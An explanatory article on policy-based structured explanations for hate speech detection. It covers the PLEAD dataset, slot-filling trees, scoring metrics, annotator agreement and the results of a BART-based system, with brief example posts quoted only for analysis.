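# Structured explanations for hate speech detection and why they are hard to produce accurately

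## What a structured explanation is and how its accuracy is scored

Hate speech detection software looks for posts that attack people for attributes such as religion, race or disability. Social media companies use it to remove posts or send them to human moderators. Many detection models output only a label, hateful or not. A structured explanation adds the grounds for the label by marking words in the post and linking each to the part of a written rule that it meets.

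Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, judge the posts "Immigrants are parasites" and "Artists are parasites" by a policy, meaning the written rules by which a platform or a research codebook forbids some posts. Their example policy, based on Facebook's Community Standards, forbids dehumanising comparisons aimed at people because of a protected characteristic. The policy's list of protected characteristics includes race, religious affiliation, disability, sexual orientation, serious disease and immigration status, but not profession. Both posts have a target and a dehumanising comparison, but the second is rude rather than hate speech because it doesn't name a protected characteristic.

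Without the policy, nobody could reliably work this out from examples. Suppose someone has seen two labelled posts, the abusive "Immigrants are parasites" and the harmless "I love artists", and must now judge "Artists are parasites". Either answer fits those examples. Two more, "I hate artists" (not abusive) and "I hate immigrants" (abusive), make "not abusive" the likelier guess, but for a bad reason, which is that the person has learned to associate the word "immigrants" with abuse. Calabrese and colleagues argue that models trained on labelled posts alone rely on group names for the same reason. They therefore replace the question "Is the post abusive?" with "Does the post violate the policy?"

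### Slots, intents and the rule that joins them

To make the new question answerable by a model, they break each policy rule into slots. A slot is an element the rule requires, such as a target or a threat. A span is a stretch of words marked in the post, and spans fill slots. The intent of a post is the policy rule it breaks, or "not hateful" if it breaks none. (The term comes from systems that parse commands, where "Call John" has the intent of placing a call. Here it names a rule, whatever the author had in mind.)

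The codebook that Calabrese and colleagues modelled comes from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and gives five hateful intents.

| Intent | Slots the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison |
| Threatening | target, protected characteristic, threatening speech |
| Derogation | target, protected characteristic, derogatory opinion |
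| Animosity | target, protected characteristic, negative opinion |
| Pro hate crime | hate entity (a hateful event, organisation or person), support |

Animosity covers implicit hate, expressed through hints, stereotypes or coded words without openly abusive wording. PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 English posts, merges animosity with derogation because the two differ mainly in how openly the post's writer states the opinion.

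The output for a post is a small tree, with the intent at the root, slots below it and words from the post at the ends. A word can fill several slots, and many words fill none. In "Immigrants are parasites", "Immigrants" fills both the target slot and the protected-characteristic slot. Keeping these slots separate is useful when they hold different words. In another example, the target is "a breastfeeding woman", the protected characteristic is "she", and the negative opinion is "can do it at home".

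A post is hateful only if every slot of at least one rule has a span and no span shows the author rejecting the message. With $S_r$ for the set of slots that rule $r$ requires, the test for a post $p$ is:

$$\text{hateful}(p) \iff \big(\exists r\ \forall s \in S_r:\ s \text{ has a span in } p\big)\ \wedge\ \text{no span in } p \text{ shows negative stance}$$

The second condition exists for counter speech, which quotes or mentions hate in order to oppose it. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" has a target, a protected characteristic and a derogatory opinion, so it fills every slot of the derogation rule. An extra slot for negative stance keeps it out of the hateful class. The scheme has no equivalent for reclaimed terms, which are derogatory words that members of a group use for themselves. Calabrese and colleagues dropped posts with reclaimed terms, which were very rare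 in their data.

Their model first marks spans and fills slots, and a fixed rule then computes the intent. They argue that this order makes the tree an explanation of the label, whereas a model that predicted the label first could only add a justification afterwards. If a model predicted both together, the label and explanation might contradict each other. But computing the label from the slots is somewhat brittle, because one missed slot can turn a hateful post into "not hateful", and one invented slot can do the reverse.

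*STATE ToxiCN* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which covers Chinese posts, uses a flatter scheme. It has four fields for each pairing of a target with the words aimed at it: the target, the argument (those words), whether the pair is hateful, and the group under attack. In "No one will ever like you, you idiot", the target is "you", the argument is "idiot", and the other two fields are both marked "non-hate". Annotators judge hatefulness separately, so the label need not follow from the target and argument, and no field distinguishes a threat from an insult. However, a post with two targets gets two sets of fields, whereas PLEAD's annotators picked one opinion per post.

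### Four ways to explain the same decision

Hate speech detectors can also produce simpler outputs than a structured explanation. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in requiring any explanation of a hate speech decision to give at least the intent, the words that make up the abuse, and the target. The table compares four kinds of output for "Immigrants are parasites" against that minimum. The free-text sentence is an invented example.

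| Output | For "Immigrants are parasites" | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic explanation | The text of the rule against dehumanising comparisons | Any reference to the words of the post |
| Highlighted words, no labels | "Immigrants", "parasites" | The role of each word, and the rule |
| Structured explanation | Target and protected characteristic: "Immigrants"; dehumanising comparison: "are parasites" | The inference from the words to the slots |
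| Free-text explanation | "The post likens immigrants to vermin, which denies their humanity." | Possibly any of the three elements, since the form guarantees none |

A generic explanation is easy to produce, because any model that can pick a rule can print the rule's text. But that text is the same for every post that breaks the rule, so a moderator who doubts the decision learns which rule was applied and still has to find the offending words alone. For this reason, Calabrese and colleagues (2022) do not count an extract from the policy as an explanation.

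Highlighted words have the opposite weakness, because they don't show what role each word plays. In *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers marked the words that justified their label, on average about 5.5 words in posts of about 23. They also chose a target community for the post as a whole, but no label links a marked word to a role. Marking "Artists" and "parasites" in the harmless post would produce the same pattern as in the hateful one, and the marks wouldn't show that the protected characteristic is missing.

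A structured explanation shows when an element is missing, because the empty slot is part of the output. It is less informative when the hostility is implied rather than stated. For example, the label "negative opinion" on "can do it at home" doesn't spell out the implication that breastfeeding women should stay out of public places. Free text can, and Calabrese and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have used written statements of what a post implies for such cases.

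Free text has no fixed form, so it isn't guaranteed to contain any particular content. In tests with *HateXScore* (2026), a set of measures for such explanations, almost all models stated a clear decision on openly hateful posts, but only some gave reasons that were both grounded in the post and in line with the policy. Fluency doesn't help readers tell good explanations from bad ones. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations on a five-point scale for how well they reflected why a text was hateful. Explanations of wrong decisions scored lower for content, though their language was sometimes still acceptable. Some also exaggerated how toxic the text was. A structured explanation can be just as wrong, but a reader or a program can check it slot by slot.

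### Who decides what the right answer is

Scoring an explanation's accuracy presupposes a right answer, but people disagree a great deal about what is hateful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and the dataset keeps their disagreements. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one view set out in the guidelines, and a disagreement is treated as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate.

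Moderation fits the prescriptive approach because a platform must make a single decision about each post. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that each post has a single true label, determined by the policy. This doesn't imply that the policy is a good one. For example, "Artists are parasites" is labelled "not hateful" because a rule-writer left professions off a list, and adding them would change the gold label.

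Detailed guidelines seem to bring people close to a single answer. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. Average agreement within each group was 73.90% for people who answered from personal feeling, 72.50% for those given a short definition of hate speech, and 93.72% for those given detailed guidelines. The improvement therefore came from the detail, not from simply having a definition. However, the task was a yes-or-no label, and people have more ways to differ when they must choose the exact words that justify a label.

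Another line of research treats the disagreement as data. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works and trace disagreement to the text, the task design and the annotators. Some of it is noise, and they cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. But some of it reflects people's experience and position. For example, community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and a majority vote can erase the insiders' reading.

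A company may still need one decision per post, but it should not treat the score of a policy-trained model as a measure of how well the model understands hate. The score measures agreement with one set of rules as certain annotators applied them. The rules also leave open some choices that affect the score. Calabrese and colleagues (2022) concede that moderators may disagree about whether an expression is a dehumanising comparison. Even when moderators agree, no policy specifies whether the span should be "are parasites" or just "parasites".

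### From matching pieces to a score

Scoring starts from a gold annotation, the human answer against which a program compares the model's output. Precision is the share of the pieces in the model's output that also appear in the gold annotation. Recall is the share of the gold pieces that the model found. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a way that stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

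Production F1 applies this formula to the tree's productions, which are the links from the intent down to slots or from a slot down to words. A model earns partial credit for each production it gets right. Exact match gives credit only if the full set of productions is right, in any order, so over a test set it is the share of explanations with no errors.

Suppose the gold annotation of "Immigrants are parasites" has six pieces: the three slots the post fills and the text span in each. A model finds all three slots and correctly marks "Immigrants" as the span for two of them, but for the dehumanising comparison it marks "parasites" instead of "are parasites". Five of the model's six pieces match the six gold pieces, so precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6, or about 83%. Exact match for this post is 0% because one span is wrong.

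The counting in this example is illustrative. Calabrese and colleagues (2025) count word by word, so "are parasites" makes two pieces. If we count only the links from slots to words, the gold annotation then has four pieces, and the model found three of them and added no false ones. Precision is 100%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 86%, but the exact match score is still zero.

Neither F1 nor exact match reflects how much an error matters. In the six-piece count, suppose a second model marks the target and the comparison perfectly but misses the protected characteristic. It produces four of the six pieces, all correct, so its F1 is 80%. That is only slightly lower than the F1 of the model that dropped the word "are", but the second model's decision changes to "not hateful". Exact match gives both models zero. The published measure also scores the links at the root of the tree, so a wrong intent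 can lower the score more than it does in this count.

This is why a single accuracy figure is of little use to a reader. On the PLEAD test posts, Calabrese and colleagues (2025) report a production F1 of 69.93% and an exact match of 25.67% for the same model. Only about one in four explanations is right in every piece, though a reader who saw only the F1 might assume that roughly seven in ten are. The researchers also let some models produce several candidate trees per post and score only the one closest to the gold annotation. This is generous, because a moderator would not know which tree to pick.

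The Chinese benchmarks instead relax the requirement that span boundaries match exactly. Hard matching requires a predicted span to be identical to the gold span, while soft matching accepts one that overlaps it enough. Span boundaries in Chinese are ambiguous because written Chinese has no spaces between words and arguments tend to be long, so Bai and colleagues report both scores, with a soft-matching threshold of 0.5. *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* (2025), an entry in a shared task on the same data, gives the full soft-matching rule. The group and the hateful label must be identical to the gold ones, and the target and argument must each match the gold text by more than 50%. The task averages the F1 scores from hard and soft matching.

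The choice between hard and soft matching can greatly change a model's score. When *SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-14B for arguments without giving it examples, the model scored 16.24 under hard matching and 46.99 under soft matching. Some of that gap surely comes from harmless differences, such as a word too many or too few, but soft matching can also count a serious error as correct. One common measure of overlap divides the number of words that two spans share by the number that they cover together. If the gold span is "are not welcome in our town" and the model marks "welcome in our town", the overlap is four words out of six, or 0.67, so the marked span passes a threshold of 0.5 even though leaving out "not" reverses the meaning.

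F1 scores from the two schemes are not comparable. F1 on target-argument-hateful-group sets counts each set as one unit, so a single wrong field loses all the credit for that set. Production F1 would still give credit for the other pieces.

### A convincing reason may not be the model's reason

All of these measures compare a model's output with what people marked, so they measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with the reasons people give. Faithfulness, a separate property, is how well the explanation reflects what caused the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement can establish only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation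 may be the worst case, because it can lead people to rely on reasoning the model did not use.

An explanation can help users without showing how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the system decided.

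Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the model's input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark supporting words, use two of them. With $m(x)$ for the probability that a model gives its chosen label on text $x$, and $r$ for the words it marked:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

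Suppose a model rates "Immigrants are parasites" as hateful with probability 0.90 and marks "are parasites" as its reason. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the marked words are removed. If the probability falls to 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.70 and the marked words affected the prediction. If it falls only to 0.85, the model was probably reacting to "Immigrants", even if the highlight looks sensible. Sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words are kept. A low value is good, because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the decision. DeYoung and colleagues offer these as simple first measures and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

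Models that compute the intent from the slots partly solve this problem. The step from slots to label is faithful by construction, because the filled slots determine the label. The earlier step of filling the slots is not guaranteed to be faithful. A model may mark "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison because it recognises the comparison, or because the word "Immigrants" stands next to it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that explanations from models claimed to be inherently interpretable need the same testing as any others.

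A model can choose the correct label for the wrong reasons, or rely on the right words and still choose the wrong label. Mathew and colleagues compared several models on one hateful post. Most of them chose the label "hate speech", as the human annotator had, but the words that drove the decision varied from model to model. BERT, a widely used language model, relied on several of the words that the annotator had marked but labelled the post "offensive". If only labels are scored, BERT fails on this post and the four models that chose "hate speech" pass, even if some relied on the wrong words.

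## Annotation studies: how far people agree on the right explanation

If two careful annotators mark different words in the same post, a model that matches one of them perfectly will still get a lower score against the other. The meaning of any accuracy score therefore depends on how often annotators disagree. PLEAD gives the most direct evidence of this, because its annotators filled policy slots.

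### How PLEAD was built

Calabrese and colleagues took PLEAD's 3,535 posts from an earlier dataset of deliberately hard cases. Its creators had asked people to write hateful posts that a hate speech classifier would pass and harmless ones that it would flag. PLEAD has 994 posts under derogation, 883 under dehumanisation, 585 under threatening, 173 under pro hate crime, and 900 that are not hateful. Most of the non-hateful posts either fill every slot of a rule except one or contain counter speech. The proportions don't match what a platform would see, because the researchers kept every post that broke one of the rarer rules and only a sample of the rest.

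Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk annotated each post. Before working on a rule, workers had to pass a three-question quiz about it, and in the pilot study nobody passed without understanding the task. They took another quiz after every batch of 30 posts. Each batch also contained two control questions, which were ordinary posts with known answers.

The earlier dataset recorded which rule each hateful post broke and whom it attacked. Calabrese and colleagues gave annotators this information along with the slots to fill, so for hateful posts the annotators only had to find the words that filled them. For non-hateful posts, they could choose from all the slots, and they concentrated on whichever opinion looked most like hate speech. Only people who had submitted at least 300 annotations of hateful posts could annotate the non-hateful ones.

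### Low overlap, high approval

The researchers measured agreement between two spans by dividing the length of the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order by the length of the longer span. An expert also reviewed half of the annotations in each category and approved those that were valid. The figures below are for hateful posts, and a range means the result varied between rules.

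| Slot | Average overlap between annotators | Approved by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Protected characteristic | 76–82% | 95–97% |
| Target | 63–71% | 97–99% |
| Hate entity | 70% | 95% |
| Threatening speech | 57% | 98% |
| Dehumanising comparison | 51% | 96% |
| Derogatory opinion | 46% | 94% |
| Support | 44% | 91% |

Annotators agree fairly well on who is under attack but much less on which words make up the attack, yet the expert accepted nearly all of their answers. Calabrese and colleagues explain this with a post that first claims homosexuality "means the end of the family" and then predicts that a sexual crime will become legal. Some annotators marked the first claim as the derogatory opinion and others marked the second. Both answers are valid, but they share no words, so the agreement score is zero.

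Span boundaries probably account for some of the gap too, since a trivial difference such as "parasites" for "are parasites" halves the overlap.

The approval figures are somewhat inflated. Judging a marked span is easier than finding one, and a reviewer may accept a reasonable answer that they would not have given themselves. There was also only one reviewer. Still, approval above 90% suggests that careless work is not the main cause of low overlap.

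### What people score on the models' own test

Calabrese and colleagues also scored people the way they scored models, by comparing one crowdworker's annotations with the others'. On non-hateful posts, people reached a production F1 of 61.52% and an exact match of 21.59%, so almost four in five of their explanations differed in at least one piece from the annotation used to check them. Most of the disagreement was over which words fill the slots, where people scored 55.80%, compared with 81.23% for which slots a post fills.

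No equivalent scores exist for hateful posts, because the researchers simplified the task by telling people in advance which rule each post broke and which slots that rule had. Someone told that a post breaks the dehumanisation rule, which has three slots, can hardly choose the wrong slots, so a score for the whole tree would have counted information people had been given as correct answers. The only human figure for hateful posts, 59.90%, covers the choice of words within each slot.

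So nobody knows how well people would produce a whole explanation for the posts that moderators most need explained, and the 61.52% is a poor standard for judging models. The 2025 model's 69.93% is higher, but it covers hateful and non-hateful posts together, so it doesn't show that the model does better than people.

### Agreement on highlighted words in other datasets

For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues selected 253 crowdworkers from the 621 who took part in a pilot study. Three people labelled each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the final label. In 919 posts, all three chose different labels. Agreement on the labels was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three annotators then highlighted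 the words that justified that label, and the researchers averaged their highlights into one gold answer. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts agreement on the highlighted words at 0.49.

The Toxic Spans competition used the broader category of toxic comments, those rude or disrespectful enough to make people want to leave a discussion. Two to seven crowdworkers highlighted the toxic parts of each of 10,629 comments from news sites (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021, *SemEval-2021 Task 5*). A character counted as toxic in the gold annotation if most of the crowdworkers who annotated that comment had marked it. Agreement was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on larger samples.

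That last figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people each mark two words in a 20-word post, with one word in common. They treat 18 of the 20 words alike, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Chance alone would give 0.82, because both leave most words unmarked. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, while F1 between the two people is 0.50. So a kappa around 0.5 on short spans means that each person marks roughly half of the words the other marks.

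Researchers disagree about how far to trust kappa here. Calabrese and colleagues avoided it because unmarked words far outnumber marked ones, which they say inflates agreement. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the competition, says the same imbalance leads to low kappa scores. In the example, raw agreement is inflated, at 90%, but kappa is not. Even if the post had 200 words, kappa would rise only to 0.49, still just below F1. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals alongside agreement scores. For a kappa based on 35 posts, the interval would be wide.

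The 2022 follow-up also found that annotators agreed more on which words were toxic when more of them considered the post toxic. Five people annotated each of 87 posts that earlier raters had judged toxic. Kappa was 0.65 on the 31 posts that all five considered toxic, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority considered toxic, and 0.48 on all 87.

About 5,000 of the 11,000 posts in that dataset ended up with no gold span, partly because the majority rule discards words that only a minority marked. But some posts have no particular offending words. One example begins "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture", where the hostility lies in the whole message. When a post had no gold span, a system received full marks if it marked nothing and zero if it marked anything. Such posts made up 6.1% of the competition's training posts but 19.7% of its test posts, according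 to *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023).

The best of 91 teams scored an F1 of 70.83% in 2021, and a simple list of toxic words scored 64.98%. Neither score is directly comparable with the kappa of 0.61, because the rule for empty posts affects the F1, and the F1 measures agreement with a majority answer. The gold spans also contain clear mistakes. *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), one team's report, found that about 10% of them did not match word boundaries. In one case, the annotation covered "ou" but not the "Y" of "You".

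More recent datasets suggest that agreement depends heavily on procedure. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) trained student annotators in three rounds for *Something Just Like TRuST*, but agreement on toxic spans reached only 0.55. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) started with 61–80% agreement on Hindi, Telugu and English posts for *X-MuTeST*. After further guidance sessions, the annotators redid the work, which raised kappa to 0.81–0.85. *MUTEX* (2026) reports 0.82 for toxic spans in Urdu.

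| Dataset | Who marked the words | Agreement on the words | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (English) | Two or three crowdworkers per post | alpha 0.49 | Muscato and colleagues |
| Toxic Spans (English) | Two to seven crowdworkers per post | kappa 0.61, later above 0.55 | Pavlopoulos and colleagues |
| TRuST (English) | Three trained students | alpha 0.55 | Atil and colleagues |
| HateBRXplain (Portuguese) | Two experts | alpha 0.62 | Muscato and colleagues |
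| X-MuTeST (three languages) | Three trained annotators per language, after repeating the work | kappa 0.81–0.85 | Rehman and colleagues |

The high scores for X-MuTeST are encouraging, but they may reflect either a better understanding of the task or annotators learning one another's habits, such as where to start a span. Both would make the gold annotations more consistent and so easier for a model to learn, but only better understanding would improve the explanations. Testing new annotators with the same written guidelines could help to separate the two.

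In none of the datasets in the table did annotators assign the marked words to policy slots. That task leaves more room for disagreement, because people can agree on which words matter and still interpret them differently. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed about the label on 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts. On posts where annotators were split between "hateful" and "offensive", pairs who chose different labels shared on average 58.6% of the words that either had marked. Pairs who chose the same label shared 56.8%, which is not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that people often see the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

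That is plausible, but HateXplain is a weak test of it. Its annotators highlighted words to justify the majority's label, even if they had chosen a different one, and Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original annotator to do the highlighting. Two people justifying the same label would be expected to mark similar words. PLEAD is not a conclusive test for hateful posts either, since its annotators knew the rule in advance.

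### Whether agreement limits accuracy

Many researchers treat human agreement as a ceiling for models. They reason that gold annotations come from people, so if a second person can match only 60% of them, the rest must be noise or personal opinion, which no model could predict. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made this their main hypothesis in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. They found, for example, that classifiers for Albanian and Spanish tweets did barely better than chance, and that the annotators' agreement with each other was hardly better. Calabrese and colleagues also present PLEAD's human scores as an upper bound.

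A model can match the gold annotation more often than two annotators match each other. Suppose that 80% of annotators would mark span A in a post and 20% would mark span B. Two annotators picked at random agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A model that always marks A agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time. If the gold annotation is the majority choice of three people, the model matches it about 90% of the time. The model scores higher because it always gives the most common answer, while either annotator in a pair may choose the other one.

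Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators made noisy yes-or-no decisions based on a single number. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. Giving the annotators different thresholds widened this gap, because the model learned a compromise between them.

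Richie and colleagues also let the annotators use a second piece of information that the model lacked, and made some of the models as noisy as the annotators. The model scored higher in 46 of the 54 combinations of settings. In all eight of the others, the annotators had the extra information, and in seven of them the model was also noisy. Annotators of real posts have plenty of information that a model may lack, such as knowledge of a local insult. Agreement also predicted model performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.48 in the simplest setting, which may be why the belief in a ceiling has lasted.

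These simulations concern yes-or-no labels, but PLEAD offers a real case with spans. PLEAD's 2022 model scored 62.04% at choosing words for the slots it had detected correctly, compared with 59.29% for people. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the model's score leaves out the slots it missed, but it suggests that the human figure is not an upper limit for models.

Disagreement still puts some limit on accuracy. In the example with spans A and B, no model can match a random annotator more than 80% of the time. In general, if $p_i(y)$ is the share of people who would give answer $y$ to post $i$, the lowest possible error on that post is:

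$$e_i^* = 1 - \max_y p_i(y)$$

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) accepts that annotator agreement is not the ceiling on classifier performance and instead tries to estimate how much error is unavoidable. On a dataset of offensive language with five annotators per post, a classifier disagreed with a random annotator 33.2% of the time. By the most cautious estimate, 13.7 percentage points of that, or about 41% of the errors, were unavoidable. Two other methods gave 62% and 64%. With so few annotators per post, researchers can show that a limit exists but can't locate it with much confidence.

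The limit is likely to be much lower for exact match than for F1. Suppose an explanation has three slots, 80% of people would choose the most common answer for each, and the choices are independent. A model that always gives the most common answer matches a random person on any one slot 80% of the time, but on all three only 51% of the time. Two people match on all three only 31% of the time. A low exact match score therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model explains badly.

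### Scoring against several valid answers

The natural way to handle a post with two valid explanations is to accept either, but most datasets merge their annotations into one. Muscato and colleagues compare several ways to merge highlighted words. A majority version keeps only the words that most annotators marked, a union version keeps every word that anyone marked, and a graded version weights each word by how many people marked it.

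None of these methods quite fits the post with two derogatory opinions. If two annotators mark the first claim and one marks the second, the majority version keeps only the first, and a model that marks the second scores zero. The union keeps both claims, so a model that marks just one, as every annotator did, loses recall, and its F1 would be 67% if the claims were of equal length. Graded weights show that the annotators disagreed, but not that the two claims were alternatives. Comparing the model with each annotator separately and keeping the best score would give 100% to a model that marks either claim. But one careless annotation would then count as a valid answer, so it would make sense to use only annotations that an expert has approved.

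Muscato and colleagues argue for softer versions in general, but their results are mixed. For one type of model, training on graded highlights raised word-level F1 from 0.651 to 0.681 on HateXplain but lowered it from 0.745 to 0.655 on the Portuguese dataset, where annotators agree more. They ran each model with only one random seed, so the gain on HateXplain, the smaller of the two changes, may well be chance.

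How much a test should tolerate differences between explanations depends on why annotators disagree. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends giving the same person the same item twice, which its review of the field found to be extremely uncommon. If annotators mark different spans the second time, much of the disagreement is noise, and more annotators or clearer rules about boundaries should reduce it. If they mark the same spans again but still differ from one another, the post probably has more than one right explanation, and a fair test would have to accept them all.

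## Benchmark tests of models that fill policy slots

Calabrese and colleagues set aside 10% of PLEAD, about 350 posts, for testing. Two rounds of work have published scores on these posts, and the best production F1 rose from 52.96% in 2022 to 69.93% in 2025.

### How the 2022 system builds an explanation

Calabrese and colleagues (2022) built their system on BART, a language model that generates one text from another. The system takes a post as input and generates the tree of slots and words as a line of text. It finds the slots first, in two passes, whereas BART systems that parse commands usually generate the intent first and use it to look for slots.

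In the first pass, BART predicts which slots occur in the post and leaves each one blank. For "Immigrants are parasites", the correct draft has blanks for the target, the protected characteristic and the dehumanising comparison. In the second pass, the system takes the post and the draft as input and fills the blanks. A fixed rule then derives the intent, in this case dehumanisation, from the filled slots.

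The second pass receives the gold draft during training but the first pass's output on new posts, so it probably cannot recover a slot that the first pass misses.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right output. The system's loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{draft}} + L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{intent}}$$

The first two parts penalise errors in the draft and in the finished tree, whether or not those errors change the decision. If the draft for "Immigrants are parasites" lacks the protected characteristic, the decision becomes "not hateful". If the draft for a harmless post with no target contains an invented threat, the decision stays the same, because the rule for threats also requires a target. The third part adds a penalty for drafts that lead to the wrong intent.

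The fixed rule can't supply this penalty itself. It returns an intent and nothing else, whereas training needs to know whether making a slot slightly more probable would help. A small neural network therefore stands in for the rule. For each slot, it takes the highest probability that the slot receives anywhere in the draft, and from these values it estimates how likely each intent is. If $\hat{p}(c)$ is its estimate for the gold intent $c$, the penalty is:

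$$L_{\text{intent}} = -\log \hat{p}(c)$$

A draft that makes the gold intent 90% likely adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that makes it 10% likely adds 2.30.

Calabrese and colleagues trained this small network on gold drafts and intents, then froze it. Otherwise, training BART could have reduced the penalty by changing the network to map wrong drafts to the right intents. After training, the fixed rule alone sets the intent, without the network.

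This design ties the explanation to the decision, so a reader who finds an invented slot can work out what the label would have been without it. But the rule only checks which slots are filled, not which words fill them. If the system finds all three slots in "Immigrants are parasites" but puts the wrong words in the comparison slot, the predicted intent is still dehumanisation. The highlighted words, which a moderator would look at first, are therefore less closely tied to the decision than the slot names are.

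### Scores of the 2022 system

The researchers compared the full system with two simpler versions of it and two baselines, BERT and an LSTM (an older type of neural network for text). The baselines assign slots to each word separately. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Production F1 | Exact match | F1 on intent | F1 on hateful or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.30% | 0.11% | 48.10% | 57.73% |
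| BERT | 35.26% | 0.00% | 52.35% | 76.77% |
| BART in one pass | 41.45% | 5.95% | 51.78% | 62.89% |
| BART with drafts | 51.92% | 13.60% | 55.07% | 69.46% |
| BART with drafts and intent loss | 52.96% | 13.88% | 57.17% | 74.84% |

BERT did not get a single explanation entirely right, yet it earned a production F1 of 35.26% because that metric gives partial credit. It also had the best score for deciding whether a post is hateful, so a good label score is no evidence of good explanations.

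Drafting the slots first improved the explanations a lot, adding about 10 points to production F1 and more than doubling exact match. The intent loss then added only 1 point to production F1 and 0.3 to exact match, but it added 5.4 points to the score for deciding whether a text is hateful. Calabrese and colleagues credit both with a large effect on the quality of the trees. The results support this for the drafts, but the intent loss seems to have helped mainly with the decision.

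Later work by the same group describes the intent score as a micro F1, which equals the share of posts labelled correctly when each post has one label. If the score for deciding whether a post is hateful is also a micro F1, 74.84% is barely better than calling every post hateful, since 74.5% of PLEAD's posts are. The intent score is more informative, because always answering "derogation", the most common intent, would be right only 28% of the time, compared with the system's 57.17%.

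The average also doesn't show how much the results differ between hateful and non-hateful posts. The full system's production F1 was 56.94% on hateful posts and 36.21% on non-hateful ones. One-pass BART had the opposite pattern, with 37.57% on hateful posts and 57.26% on non-hateful ones. A likely reason is that the one-pass version leaves out more slots, which makes the explanation of a hateful post much worse but matters little when the gold annotation has few slots. The full system fills more slots, including some that non-hateful posts don't have.

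(Calabrese and colleagues write that the full system is worse at choosing slots on hateful posts. Their results table has it the other way round, with 62.79% on hateful posts and 28.61% on the rest, and the overall score of 56.29% is only possible if the table is right.)

The weakness on harmless posts matters to a platform because a wrong explanation of a harmless post accuses someone unfairly. PLEAD probably exaggerates the problem, since its harmless posts are deliberately close to hate speech. But the posts that moderators review are also likely to be closer to hate speech than the average post.

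### Errors in 50 test posts

Calabrese and colleagues reviewed the output of all five trained copies of the system on 50 test posts and found that the copies tended to make the same kinds of mistake.

In posts with several targets, the system often attached the hateful words to the wrong one, particularly if the post only hinted at the right one. One post demeans a group of people and then mentions another group that supposedly controls them. The system marked the insult correctly but named the supposed controllers as its target. A post can still get the right label when the explanation misstates who is under attack. In another post, the writer disguised the name of the threatened group with altered spelling. The system missed the group, took "I" as the target, and gave a reading consistent with that target.

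The system also confused similar slots. It labelled the complaint that foxes "steal natural resources" as a dehumanising comparison rather than a derogatory opinion. The researchers consider this mistake reasonable because the policy treats comparisons to criminals as dehumanising and annotators often marked them that way.

The system tended to miss protected characteristics in posts that it correctly judged harmless. In a post welcoming more refugees, it marked "refugees" as the target but not as the protected characteristic. This omission lowers production F1 and rules out an exact match, but it doesn't affect the label because the post contains no hostile opinion.

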